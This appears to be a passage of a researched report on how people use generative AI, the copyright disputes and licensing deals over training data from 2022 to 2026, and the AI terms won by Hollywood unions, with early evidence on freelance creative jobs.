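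In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text they had supplied. An email that a person drafts and ChatGPT improves is partly human and partly machine-made, which complicates any estimate of how much published text is machine-made. Writing was the largest category of work messages, at about 40%, but the share of all messages that were about work fell from 47% to 27%.

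The best independent evidence on what people outside the United States use chatbots for comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country were personal, and the rest were split about equally between work and coursework. Writing made up 21.5%, close to OpenAI's worldwide figure. When the researchers grouped conversations by subject without using OpenAI's categories, the largest topic was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and health in India and Brazil.

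The participants came from Clickworker, a paid online piecework site, and two thirds were men. They are younger and more at ease with computers than the general population of their countries, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people there use ChatGPT. It is still valuable as a check on OpenAI's figures, because the researchers had access to the actual conversations, while OpenAI publishes only totals.

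### Fifty billion pictures

Multimedia reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026, and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company calls it the fastest-growing use, though the share is not much higher than in mid-2025. This is consistent with Pew's finding that 24% of adults make or edit images or video, since many people do it occasionally but few do it most of the time.

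People had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Gemini by May 2026, after the company introduced its Nano Banana image models in late 2025, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a news brief labelled as AI-written. That figure is plausible compared with Google's, but it needs a better source.

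Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who work at Google, used software to sort 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without looking at any picture or prompt. They found people designing logos and restaurant menus, putting jewellery on models for online shops, redrawing floor plans and making physics diagrams. The social uses included Polaroid-style photographs, Brazil football shirts and scenes of the user crying with a celebrity in a convenience store at night. Memes and absurd humour were rare. In nearly 80% of the social conversations, users asked for people in the picture.

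The study is a good catalogue of ordinary uses but a poor guide to harmful ones. The team kept only conversations whose purpose was clear, and kept social ones only if they matched known online trends, so the results cannot show how often users put a real person into a picture without asking. They also show little about imitation of working artists. Users named Rembrandt and Salvador Dalí most often, but the team searched only for the 200 artists most popular on Google, which would leave out an illustrator with a modest following.

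### Was it the fastest adoption ever?

Chatterji and colleagues wrote that the speed of ChatGPT's spread around the world "has no precedent". Verasight concluded that Americans had taken up AI about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones.

That comparison is between using a chatbot and owning a television. An adult who asked a chatbot a single question in December counts as an adopter, while a family in the 1950s had to buy an expensive television set. ChatGPT is free and works on phones and computers that people already have. Only 3% of the non-users in Verasight's own survey gave cost as a reason. A free web page is likely to spread faster than a television, even if people value the two equally.

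The chart's dates are also unreliable. Verasight says AI took two years to reach a level of use that mobile phones took eight years to reach, but ChatGPT was already three years old when the survey took place. Verasight also says 65% of Americans owned a television by late 1950. Nielsen's historical estimates put televisions in about 9% of American homes that year, and in about 65% only in 1955. Correcting this error would help Verasight's case by showing that television spread more slowly, but the error makes the chart harder to trust.

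Facebook, another free online service, is a better comparison. ChatGPT took about three years and eight months to reach a billion users. Facebook took six years according to BNN Bloomberg, and eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which counts from launch day. The figures probably differ because Facebook began as a site for students in 2004 and opened to everyone in 2006. ChatGPT was much faster by either figure, and by a stricter standard, since its billion is weekly users and Facebook's was monthly. However, fewer than half as many people were online when Facebook reached a billion in 2012 as when ChatGPT did. Testing the claim about every consumer technology would require a measure that means the same thing for a chatbot and a television, and neither source has one.

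### Widespread use, little enthusiasm

Americans have taken up these tools, but in the Pew survey 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Some 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

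The under-30s use chatbots more than any other age group and are the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting harm to society and 14% expecting benefit. Older people are more often unsure, but that does not explain the difference, because pessimists outnumber optimists by more than three to one among the under-30s and by a little over two to one among the over-65s. Verasight also found that adults under 30 were the most likely to strongly agree that the rise of AI made them anxious, at 28%.

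People often use AI tools without trusting the answers. Of those who told the Census Bureau that their household used AI, only 13.8% said they trusted the information the tools gave them, but 42.3% said the tools made them more productive. Kemp reports that in organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees say it has improved productivity, while 18% of all US employees think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years.

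People view AI's effect on their own creativity more favorably than its effect on society's. In the Pew survey, 21% of adults said chatbots helped their own creativity and 11% said they hurt it, although adults under 30 were nearly evenly split, at 25% and 20%. When Verasight asked about society, 62% were very or extremely concerned about losing human creativity and interaction, slightly more than were that concerned about AI-generated misinformation.

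## Training on other people's work: protest, lawsuits and licences, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 illustrators filled ArtStation, a portfolio site where film and game studios look for artists, with copies of an image showing the letters "AI" under a red prohibition sign. AI-generated pictures had been appearing among the site's featured work, and members suspected that the programs had learned from their portfolios. The suspicion was reasonable, since LAION had gathered its billions of image links and captions from the open web without asking anyone. ArtStation responded with a "NoAI" tag for marking pictures that AI companies were not to train on, but it had no effect on pictures they had already copied.

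Some artists objected to people using AI to imitate their individual styles. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, found that strangers were typing his name into prompts to get pictures like his. By September 2022 his name appeared in about 93,000 prompts collected by Lexica, a search engine for AI images. He worried that people looking for his paintings online would find the imitations instead.

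### The argument over consent

Creators argue that companies copied their work in full, for profit, to build a product that competes with them. The companies pay for processors and electricity but not for the pictures and books, which the product needs just as much. A student of Rutkowski's takes years to learn his style and then paints one picture at a time, whereas a model's users can make thousands in an afternoon. Copyright is supposed to give people a reason to create, and creators say it fails if a company can use their existing work to undercut what they make next. They want companies to ask permission, name their sources and pay.

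Developers reply that copyright protects a particular picture or passage, and that anyone may use the style, facts and techniques in it. They argue that training extracts patterns from works, as a person does by studying them, and that the copies are a step towards making something new. Stable Diffusion's 4-gigabyte file can't hold its training pictures, because even if there were only 600 million, it would have less than seven bytes for each. American courts have already allowed Google to scan millions of books to make them searchable. Developers add that nobody could find and pay the owners of billions of web pages, so a duty to license everything would leave only the richest companies able to build models.

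The comparison with human learning is the developers' weaker argument, because a person can study a painting without copying it, while a company has to copy it to train a model. The seven-byte argument is stronger, but it relies on an average, and a model can memorise a few works while storing almost nothing of the rest. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and extracted near-copies of about 100 of them from the model.

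### How fair use works

American copyright law has no special rule for AI training, so most of the US cases depend on fair use, which allows some copying of protected work without permission. A judge weighs four factors, with no set formula for combining them: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

Thomson Reuters, the plaintiff in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used material derived from the headnotes to train a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions.

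Under the first factor, courts consider whether the copying serves a new purpose (a "transformative" use) and whether it is commercial. Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, so the appeals court called its use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A general chatbot does many things that a novel doesn't, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) noted a growing consensus among judges that training such a chatbot is highly transformative.

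The second factor gives creative works more protection than factual ones. This helped Ross, because headnotes involve little creativity, but it helps novelists and illustrators against AI companies. The third factor, the amount copied, looks bad for developers, who usually copy whole works. But judges also consider how much copying the purpose requires and how much of the work reaches the public, which helped Ross because its customers never saw the headnotes.

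The fourth factor is harm to the market for the work. The trial judge in the case between Thomson Reuters and Ross gave it the most weight, followed by the first factor, according to Klehr Harrison's *In a first of its kind ruling, a Delaware federal court rejects*. He decided both factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, and Thomson Reuters won.

Copyright owners say that AI training can harm their market in several ways. The most direct is substitution, in which a chatbot reproduces so much of an article that the reader no longer needs to buy it. Owners also count the lost fees that the company would have paid for a training licence. Developers call this circular, because anyone who copies without paying avoids a fee the owner could have wanted to charge, so the market-harm factor would always favour the owner. Owners answer that AI companies now buy such licences, so the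 loss is real. The Ross trial judge accepted that a market for training data counts. The most disputed harm is market dilution, in which a model's output floods the market with competing works that don't copy any protected passages.

In *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, revised his 2023 decision and rejected Ross's fair use defence. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026, in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

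The two sides drew opposite lessons from the ruling. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and objected to its handling of merger, the principle that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. Ross copied a competitor's material to compete for the same customers, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases about chatbots trained on most of the web. It would matter more for a company that trained a model on news in order to sell news.

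### The artists, Getty and *The New York Times*

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in San Francisco in January 2023. The judge dismissed most of their claims that October but let them try again. In August 2024 he allowed them to pursue the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected motions during 2026 that could decide the case. The court still had not ruled on fair use at the end of July 2026, when the law professor Jorge Contreras listed the rulings on training so far. His list covered three cases, Ross and two about books (Contreras, 2026).

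Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, also in January 2023. It dropped its main claim about training during the trial in June 2025, because it had no evidence that the company had trained the model in Britain. Getty still argued that making the finished model available there amounted to importing an infringing copy of its photographs. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument, because the model's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions of Stable Diffusion that sometimes produced imitations of its watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal against her decision on the importation claim.

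Stability AI's victory in London therefore does little to clarify whether other developers may train a model in Britain. Getty also has a case in California, which appears on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025).

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint quoted long passages of *Times* articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the chatbot with prompts that ordinary users wouldn't write. Other publishers' cases have since joined it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the news organisations now claim rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion if the court counted every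 work separately.

Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, but she or he had not done so by 2 November 2026. The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft and has told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also supports the companies, and its *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls the litigation the most important opportunity yet to settle the question. The news organisations argue that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

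The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed what may be the most useful brief, though OpenAI left it out of its published selection. The brief supports neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching current web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A reader who gets today's article from a chatbot has little reason to visit the newspaper, so the evidence that chatbots substitute for the original could be much stronger for fetched articles than for training.

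### Two book rulings in one week

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models trained on books. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Both found that training was highly transformative, refused to count lost licence fees as harm to the authors, and ruled for the company on the training claims. Neither group of authors had shown that a model's output reproduced their books. Meta's model could be made to produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

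They disagreed about dilution. The authors suing Anthropic said that its model, Claude, would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. In his view, copyright protects authors against copying but not against competition.

Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a human writer needs. He reasoned that if the defendant's copying makes all those books possible, they are one of the effects of copying that the fourth factor covers. He expected dilution to decide many cases in the authors' favour, particularly for ordinary romance and spy novels, whose readers might accept a substitute. But the 13 authors before him had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Meta won, in a ruling that applied only to them.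 Contreras's summary of the ruling is that training is usually unfair and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering".

Alsup's strongest point is that a new spy novel that copies nothing from older ones is lawful however many sales it takes from them. Chhabria can answer that the authors are suing over the copying that came before the new novel, not over the novel itself, and that fair use has always required judges to ask what would happen if everyone copied in that way. His theory is hard to prove, though, because a novelist would have to show that AI-generated books reduced her sales and that the fall was connected to the copying of books like hers. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026.

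The US Copyright Office had taken a position close to Chhabria's a month earlier, in a May 2025 report on training. It concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some wouldn't. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports this conclusion alongside the two rulings. The Office accepted dilution as a possible harm and said that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a developer. It recommended letting the licensing market develop before Congress acted. The report does not bind judges, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after it appeared.

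### Why the pirated copies mattered

Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup accepted as fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained, Alsup treated the library as a separate act of copying that needed its own justification. He found none, reasoning that a later lawful use of the text did not excuse pirating books the company could have bought.

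Chhabria instead judged Meta's downloads of pirated books by their eventual purpose, training, and found them fair use as well. He did not decide whether Meta had also distributed books through its file-sharing software, which can upload pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. As of July 2026, according to Contreras, no appeal on fair use was under way and a trial was due on the remaining issues. Publishers and authors had by then brought another suit against Meta.

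Alsup's approach exposed Anthropic to very large damages. US law allows $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 books eventually covered, Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion. In late August 2025, before a jury could set the amount, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

The settlement covers far fewer books than Anthropic downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and because a book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the Copyright Office in time. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported.

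Dividing the $1.5 billion settlement by 482,460 books gives $3,109 per book. Legal fees and administrative costs come out first, but the rest is shared only among the books that somebody claimed. Claims covered 440,490 books, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees awarded | about $101,500,000 |
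| Litigation expenses, as requested | $2,779,950 |
| Reserve for costs, as requested | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors | $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | about $1,377,455,000 |
| Per claimed book | about $3,127 |

The fee figure comes from Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The expenses and reserve come from Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, which estimated $2,931.62 per book when the lawyers were asking for $187.5 million. The judge also cut each named author's award for leading the case from the requested $50,000 to $15,000. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the lawyers' fees at about $2,953 an hour, so each named author's award equals the fee for about five hours of a lawyer's work.

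For most trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the money equally (Publishers Weekly, 2025), which leaves an author with about $1,560. The first instalment is about 70% of the total, or roughly $1,095 for the author. Payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Site. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment into the fund.

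The settlement does not pay authors for the use of their books in training. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said the deal "simply resolves narrow claims about how certain materials were obtained", as quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it would owe authors nothing more. The settlement gave other copyright owners a reason to look for piracy. In January 2026 a group of music publishers already suing Anthropic over song lyrics filed a second suit, accusing it of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs.

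The number of cases has grown quickly since the book rulings. The site ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 46 US copyright suits against AI companies at the end of June 2025 in its regularly updated *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024). It counted 65 that December, and its *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) showed 128 in July 2026.

### Song lyrics in Munich and Darth Vader in Los Angeles

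GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had been enough to get ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It found that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and that storing them this way was copying even though they were held only as numbers. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what they prompted, but the court held the company responsible. OpenAI disputed the decision, which was open to appeal.

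The ruling came a week after the one in London and seems to contradict it, but the judges had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics, while Getty's case on this point didn't depend on the model reproducing any particular photograph. Both judges could be right about the facts, since a model can memorise a hit song that appears on thousands of web pages and retain nothing recognisable of a photograph that appeared only once in its training data. But they disagree about whether, in law, a model can be a copy of something it doesn't store in readable form.

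The film studios are using the kind of evidence that worked in Munich. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints show Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and Batman beside the originals. Copyright covers distinctive characters as well as individual film frames, so the studios don't have to show that Midjourney reproduced an exact image. Midjourney says its training was fair use and that its customers are responsible for how they use the pictures. Contreras's July 2026 list contains no fair use ruling in either case. The three studios have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company, over its video generator Hailuo.

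The studios may well have a stronger claim than Andersen and her fellow artists, because copyright protects a recognisable character such as Shrek but not an illustrator's style. Many illustrators object most to the imitation of their style.

### Opting out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. Owners can opt out, except from mining by universities and other research organisations. For online material, they must do so in a form that software can read. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

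The opt-out has been hard to use. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock photo site whose terms forbade automated copying. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges did not accept that terms written in ordinary English were machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The Munich court held that the mining rule covers copies made for analysis, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model.

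Britain allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception that copyright holders could opt out of, much like the EU's. Musicians and writers fiercely opposed it. Only 3% of those who answered the government's online questionnaire supported that option, although people with the most at stake tend to be the ones who answer. Parliament then required the government to report on the subject. In its report of March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the existing law in place.

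Website owners usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay away. Crawlers are programs that visit and copy web pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the file applies only to future visits, so it doesn't delete copies already made. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so an artist who blocked crawlers in 2023 could already have 15 years of work in it, and companies had already trained models on datasets built from the archive.

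The finished model is even harder to correct. No row of its weights corresponds to a single picture, so a developer can't simply delete one artist's contribution. The dependable method is to retrain the model without the pictures, which is expensive for a large model. Even that wouldn't be enough for open-weight models, because thousands of people already have the old version. The artist's robots.txt file also applies only to her own site, so crawlers can still collect her drawing if a fan posts it on a blog that allows them.

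Some artists have tried to make their pictures useless for training. In March 2023, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Glaze, which makes barely noticeable changes to a picture so that a model learns the wrong style from it. Their later tool, Nightshade, is meant to damage the model itself, for example by making it learn something closer to cats from pictures of dogs. In the team's own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a model's response to a particular prompt. In independent tests reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) removed the protection of Glaze and similar tools with simple methods such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software. LightShed, a program that another team presented in 2025, detected Nightshade's alterations 99.98% of the time and could remove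 most of them. Artists can't update the protection on pictures that others have already downloaded, so there is no time limit on attempts to break it.

### Licences, and who gets the money

While these cases were in court, some AI companies started to pay for licences. OpenAI signed deals with the Associated Press in 2023 and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, while continuing to sue OpenAI. Such deals help copyright owners in court because they are evidence of a market for training data. But some of the money may be for avoiding a lawsuit or for the right to show current articles in a chatbot's answers, so we can't tell from the sums what training alone is worth.

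In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $5,000 a title for a three-year licence to train AI on their books, split equally between author and publisher. Each author could refuse. Those who accepted would get $2,500 a title, compared with about $1,560 from the Anthropic settlement. At $5,000 each, licensing all 482,460 books in the settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. That is within reach of a company that could pay $1.5 billion for having pirated them, but it supports the developers' warning that small competitors couldn't afford to license everything.

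Some record companies that sued AI music services later licensed music to them. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which generate complete songs from a prompt, in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies that November. Udio agreed to become a licensed service whose songs stay on its platform. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices and compositions. Universal and Sony did not join the Suno deal and continued their suit.

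Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. The deal fell through because OpenAI decided to close Sora in March 2026.

In nearly all these deals the money goes to the copyright owner, who often isn't the person who made the work. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so it can license an article without asking the reporter or sharing the fee. A studio owns the characters its employees draw. A musician's share depends on their contract with the record company. Authors are better placed because they usually keep the copyright and grant the publisher only certain rights. Freelance illustrators tend to own their pictures but have no large catalogue to sell and nobody to negotiate for them. Many also never registered their work with the Copyright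 Office, and without timely registration they can't claim the statutory damages that made the book case worth $1.5 billion.

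## Creative jobs and pay since the 2023 strikes

Hollywood's writers and actors get little of the money from AI licences, but their unions are strong enough to stop production. In 2023 both unions made generative AI part of a wider dispute over pay, staffing and streaming. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, followed on 14 July. The two had not been on strike at the same time since 1960.

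### What the writers won in 2023

On the eve of its strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2023) published its demands beside the studios' replies. It wanted a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI text as source material, and training AI on its members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about technology. Most of the other demands were about money and staffing. The guild valued its package at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million.

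Writers could go back to work on 27 September, with an immediate 5% rise in most minimum rates (DLA Piper, 2023). Under the AI terms, listed in the Writers Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* guide, nothing that AI produces counts as "literary material", the contract's name for the scripts and other writing that earn a writer pay and credit. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it, it must treat her as the screenplay's first writer and can't pay her only a rewrite fee. This removes much of the saving from generating a first draft. The studio must also tell her if it gives her AI-generated material. It can't make her use a program such as ChatGPT, though she may choose to use one if the studio agrees.

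The writers got most of what they wanted on scripts, but on AI training the guild only reserved the right to argue later that using members' scripts breaks the contract or the law. The AI terms also do not guarantee anyone a job, so a studio can use AI to sort through story ideas and then order fewer scripts without breaking them.

### Consent and pay for digital replicas

Actors worried about digital replicas, generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice that a producer uses in place of a performance. According to SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever without asking again. The AMPTP called this false. In a statement quoted in Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike*, it said its proposal let producers use a background actor's replica only in the production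 that had hired the actor. The studios' full proposal was never public.

The actors' strike ended in November, and members ratified the contract on 5 December with 78% in favour. The contract covers two main kinds of digital replica, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*: those a producer makes while employing the actor and those it makes independently. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that a producer normally has to give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan and describe the intended use in reasonable detail, in a clause that the actor signs or initials separately. Time spent being scanned counts as work time.

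Pay depends on where the producer uses the replica. For the film the actor was scanned for, the producer estimates how many days the scenes would have taken in person. The actor is usually paid for that many days, at their own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, plus residuals (the payments actors receive when a film is shown again). To use the replica in another film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate a fee. If the producer makes a replica without the actor's participation, for instance from old footage, the producer has to negotiate with the actor, but the contract sets no minimum. Background actors get no extra pay when their replica appears in the production they were scanned for, but the producer can't use it to avoid hiring them for work they would otherwise have had.

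The right to consent is limited, because a producer may refuse to hire anyone who declines to be scanned. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members this and added that some producers had already made scanning a condition of employment, though less openly. A star can turn down a scan and keep the part, but someone hoping for two days' work on a television series probably can't.

The 2023 contract did least about synthetic performers, which are generated characters that don't resemble any recognisable actor. Producers had to notify the union and bargain with it before using one. An individual actor had a say only if the producer used their name or features in the prompt, as in "eyes like Performer A", and the result resembled them.

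### Video games, advertising and the 2026 renewals

Video game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024 after more than 18 months of talks, according to SAG-AFTRA. They suspended the strike in June 2025, when the two sides reached a tentative deal with "guardrails" on AI (Michigan Public, 2025). Members approved the deal by 95% to 5%. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* gives the terms: an immediate raise of 15.17%, three further raises of 3%, and consent and disclosure rules for digital replicas. With compounding, minimum pay will be about 26% higher by November 2027. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't use their replicas to keep working on a game.

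The union's 2025 contract for commercials went further on pay. According to SAG-AFTRA, advertisers must pay one and a half times the normal session fee when they generate a performance from a replica, and they can't train AI on performers' data without consent. The higher fee makes using a replica more expensive than hiring the actor, at least before counting savings on studios, crew and travel.

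Both Hollywood contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and neither union went on strike. The writers' new agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections and requires a studio to notify the WGA if it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for talks, including about payment, but the studio does not have to pay the writers anything. The WGA's summary of the agreement devotes far more space to its health fund than to AI, and the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the summary as fairly light on AI.

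The actors got more. A studio may no longer use a performer's replica to replace them during a strike, and it needs a business reason it can explain before it scans anyone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement*. The most contested terms concerned synthetic performers. Publicity around Tilly Norwood, a generated "actress", had alarmed many SAG-AFTRA members in 2025, and people expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", a payment into a fund equal to what a human would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said this was out of the question because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

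A producer who wants a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play has to show that it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a replica of a human. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the human's pay. But the contract doesn't define significant additional value, so the first arbitrators will largely decide how strong the protection is. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will put producers off, as will a process that he expects to take about a month. These may deter a studio with a shooting schedule to keep, but they are less of a deterrent if synthetic performers become so cheap that a producer can save more than the likely damages.

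SAG-AFTRA's deal with the major studios took effect on 1 July and runs for four years. Fewer than one in five members voted on it. Of those who did, 91% supported it, according to the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*.

### Separating AI from everything else

It is harder to establish whether generative AI has reduced creative workers' income, because so much else changed at the same time. American interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, and companies cut the marketing budgets that pay for a lot of copywriting and illustration. Demand for online freelancers had boomed during the pandemic and was falling back. In Hollywood, streaming services had started to order fewer shows before AI tools were capable of producing one. The Writers Guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the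 season before. The strikes took up months of that season, and in 2026 the guild still blamed the shortage of jobs on "industry contraction" and did not mention AI.

Most of the research deals with this problem through difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that AI affects with the change in a similar group that it affects less. Here is an invented example, using jobs posted on a freelance website each month:

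| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jobs | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Video-editing jobs | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Writing jobs fell by 30%, from 1,000 to 700, but high interest rates would have reduced writing work somewhat even without ChatGPT. Jobs for video editors, who faced the same interest rates but little competition from AI in 2023, fell by 10%. If writing jobs would also have fallen by 10% without ChatGPT, 900 would have remained. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of 200 jobs, or 22% of those 900.

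The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the pandemic had inflated demand for writing more than for video editing, and the end of that boom alone would have cut writing jobs by 20%, the expected number of writing jobs would be 800 and ChatGPT's effect would shrink to 12.5%. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT appeared, which helps but can't rule out another shock that hit writers at about the same time.

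### The first evidence, from freelance platforms

Economists looked first at freelance websites, where clients hire for one task at a time. A client there can replace a worker with software by not posting the next job, without having to make anyone redundant as an employer would.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected work histories from January 2022 to April 2023 for about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites. They compared people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the second group. The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was around $10 a month. Freelancers with good records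 and high rates did no better than the rest, and may have done worse.

Designers and artists saw almost the same falls after the release of image generators, 2.1% in jobs and 5.2% in earnings. This half of the study is less convincing because Hui and colleagues date the change to April 2022, months before most people could use DALL·E 2 or Midjourney. Any drop in those first few months must have had another cause.

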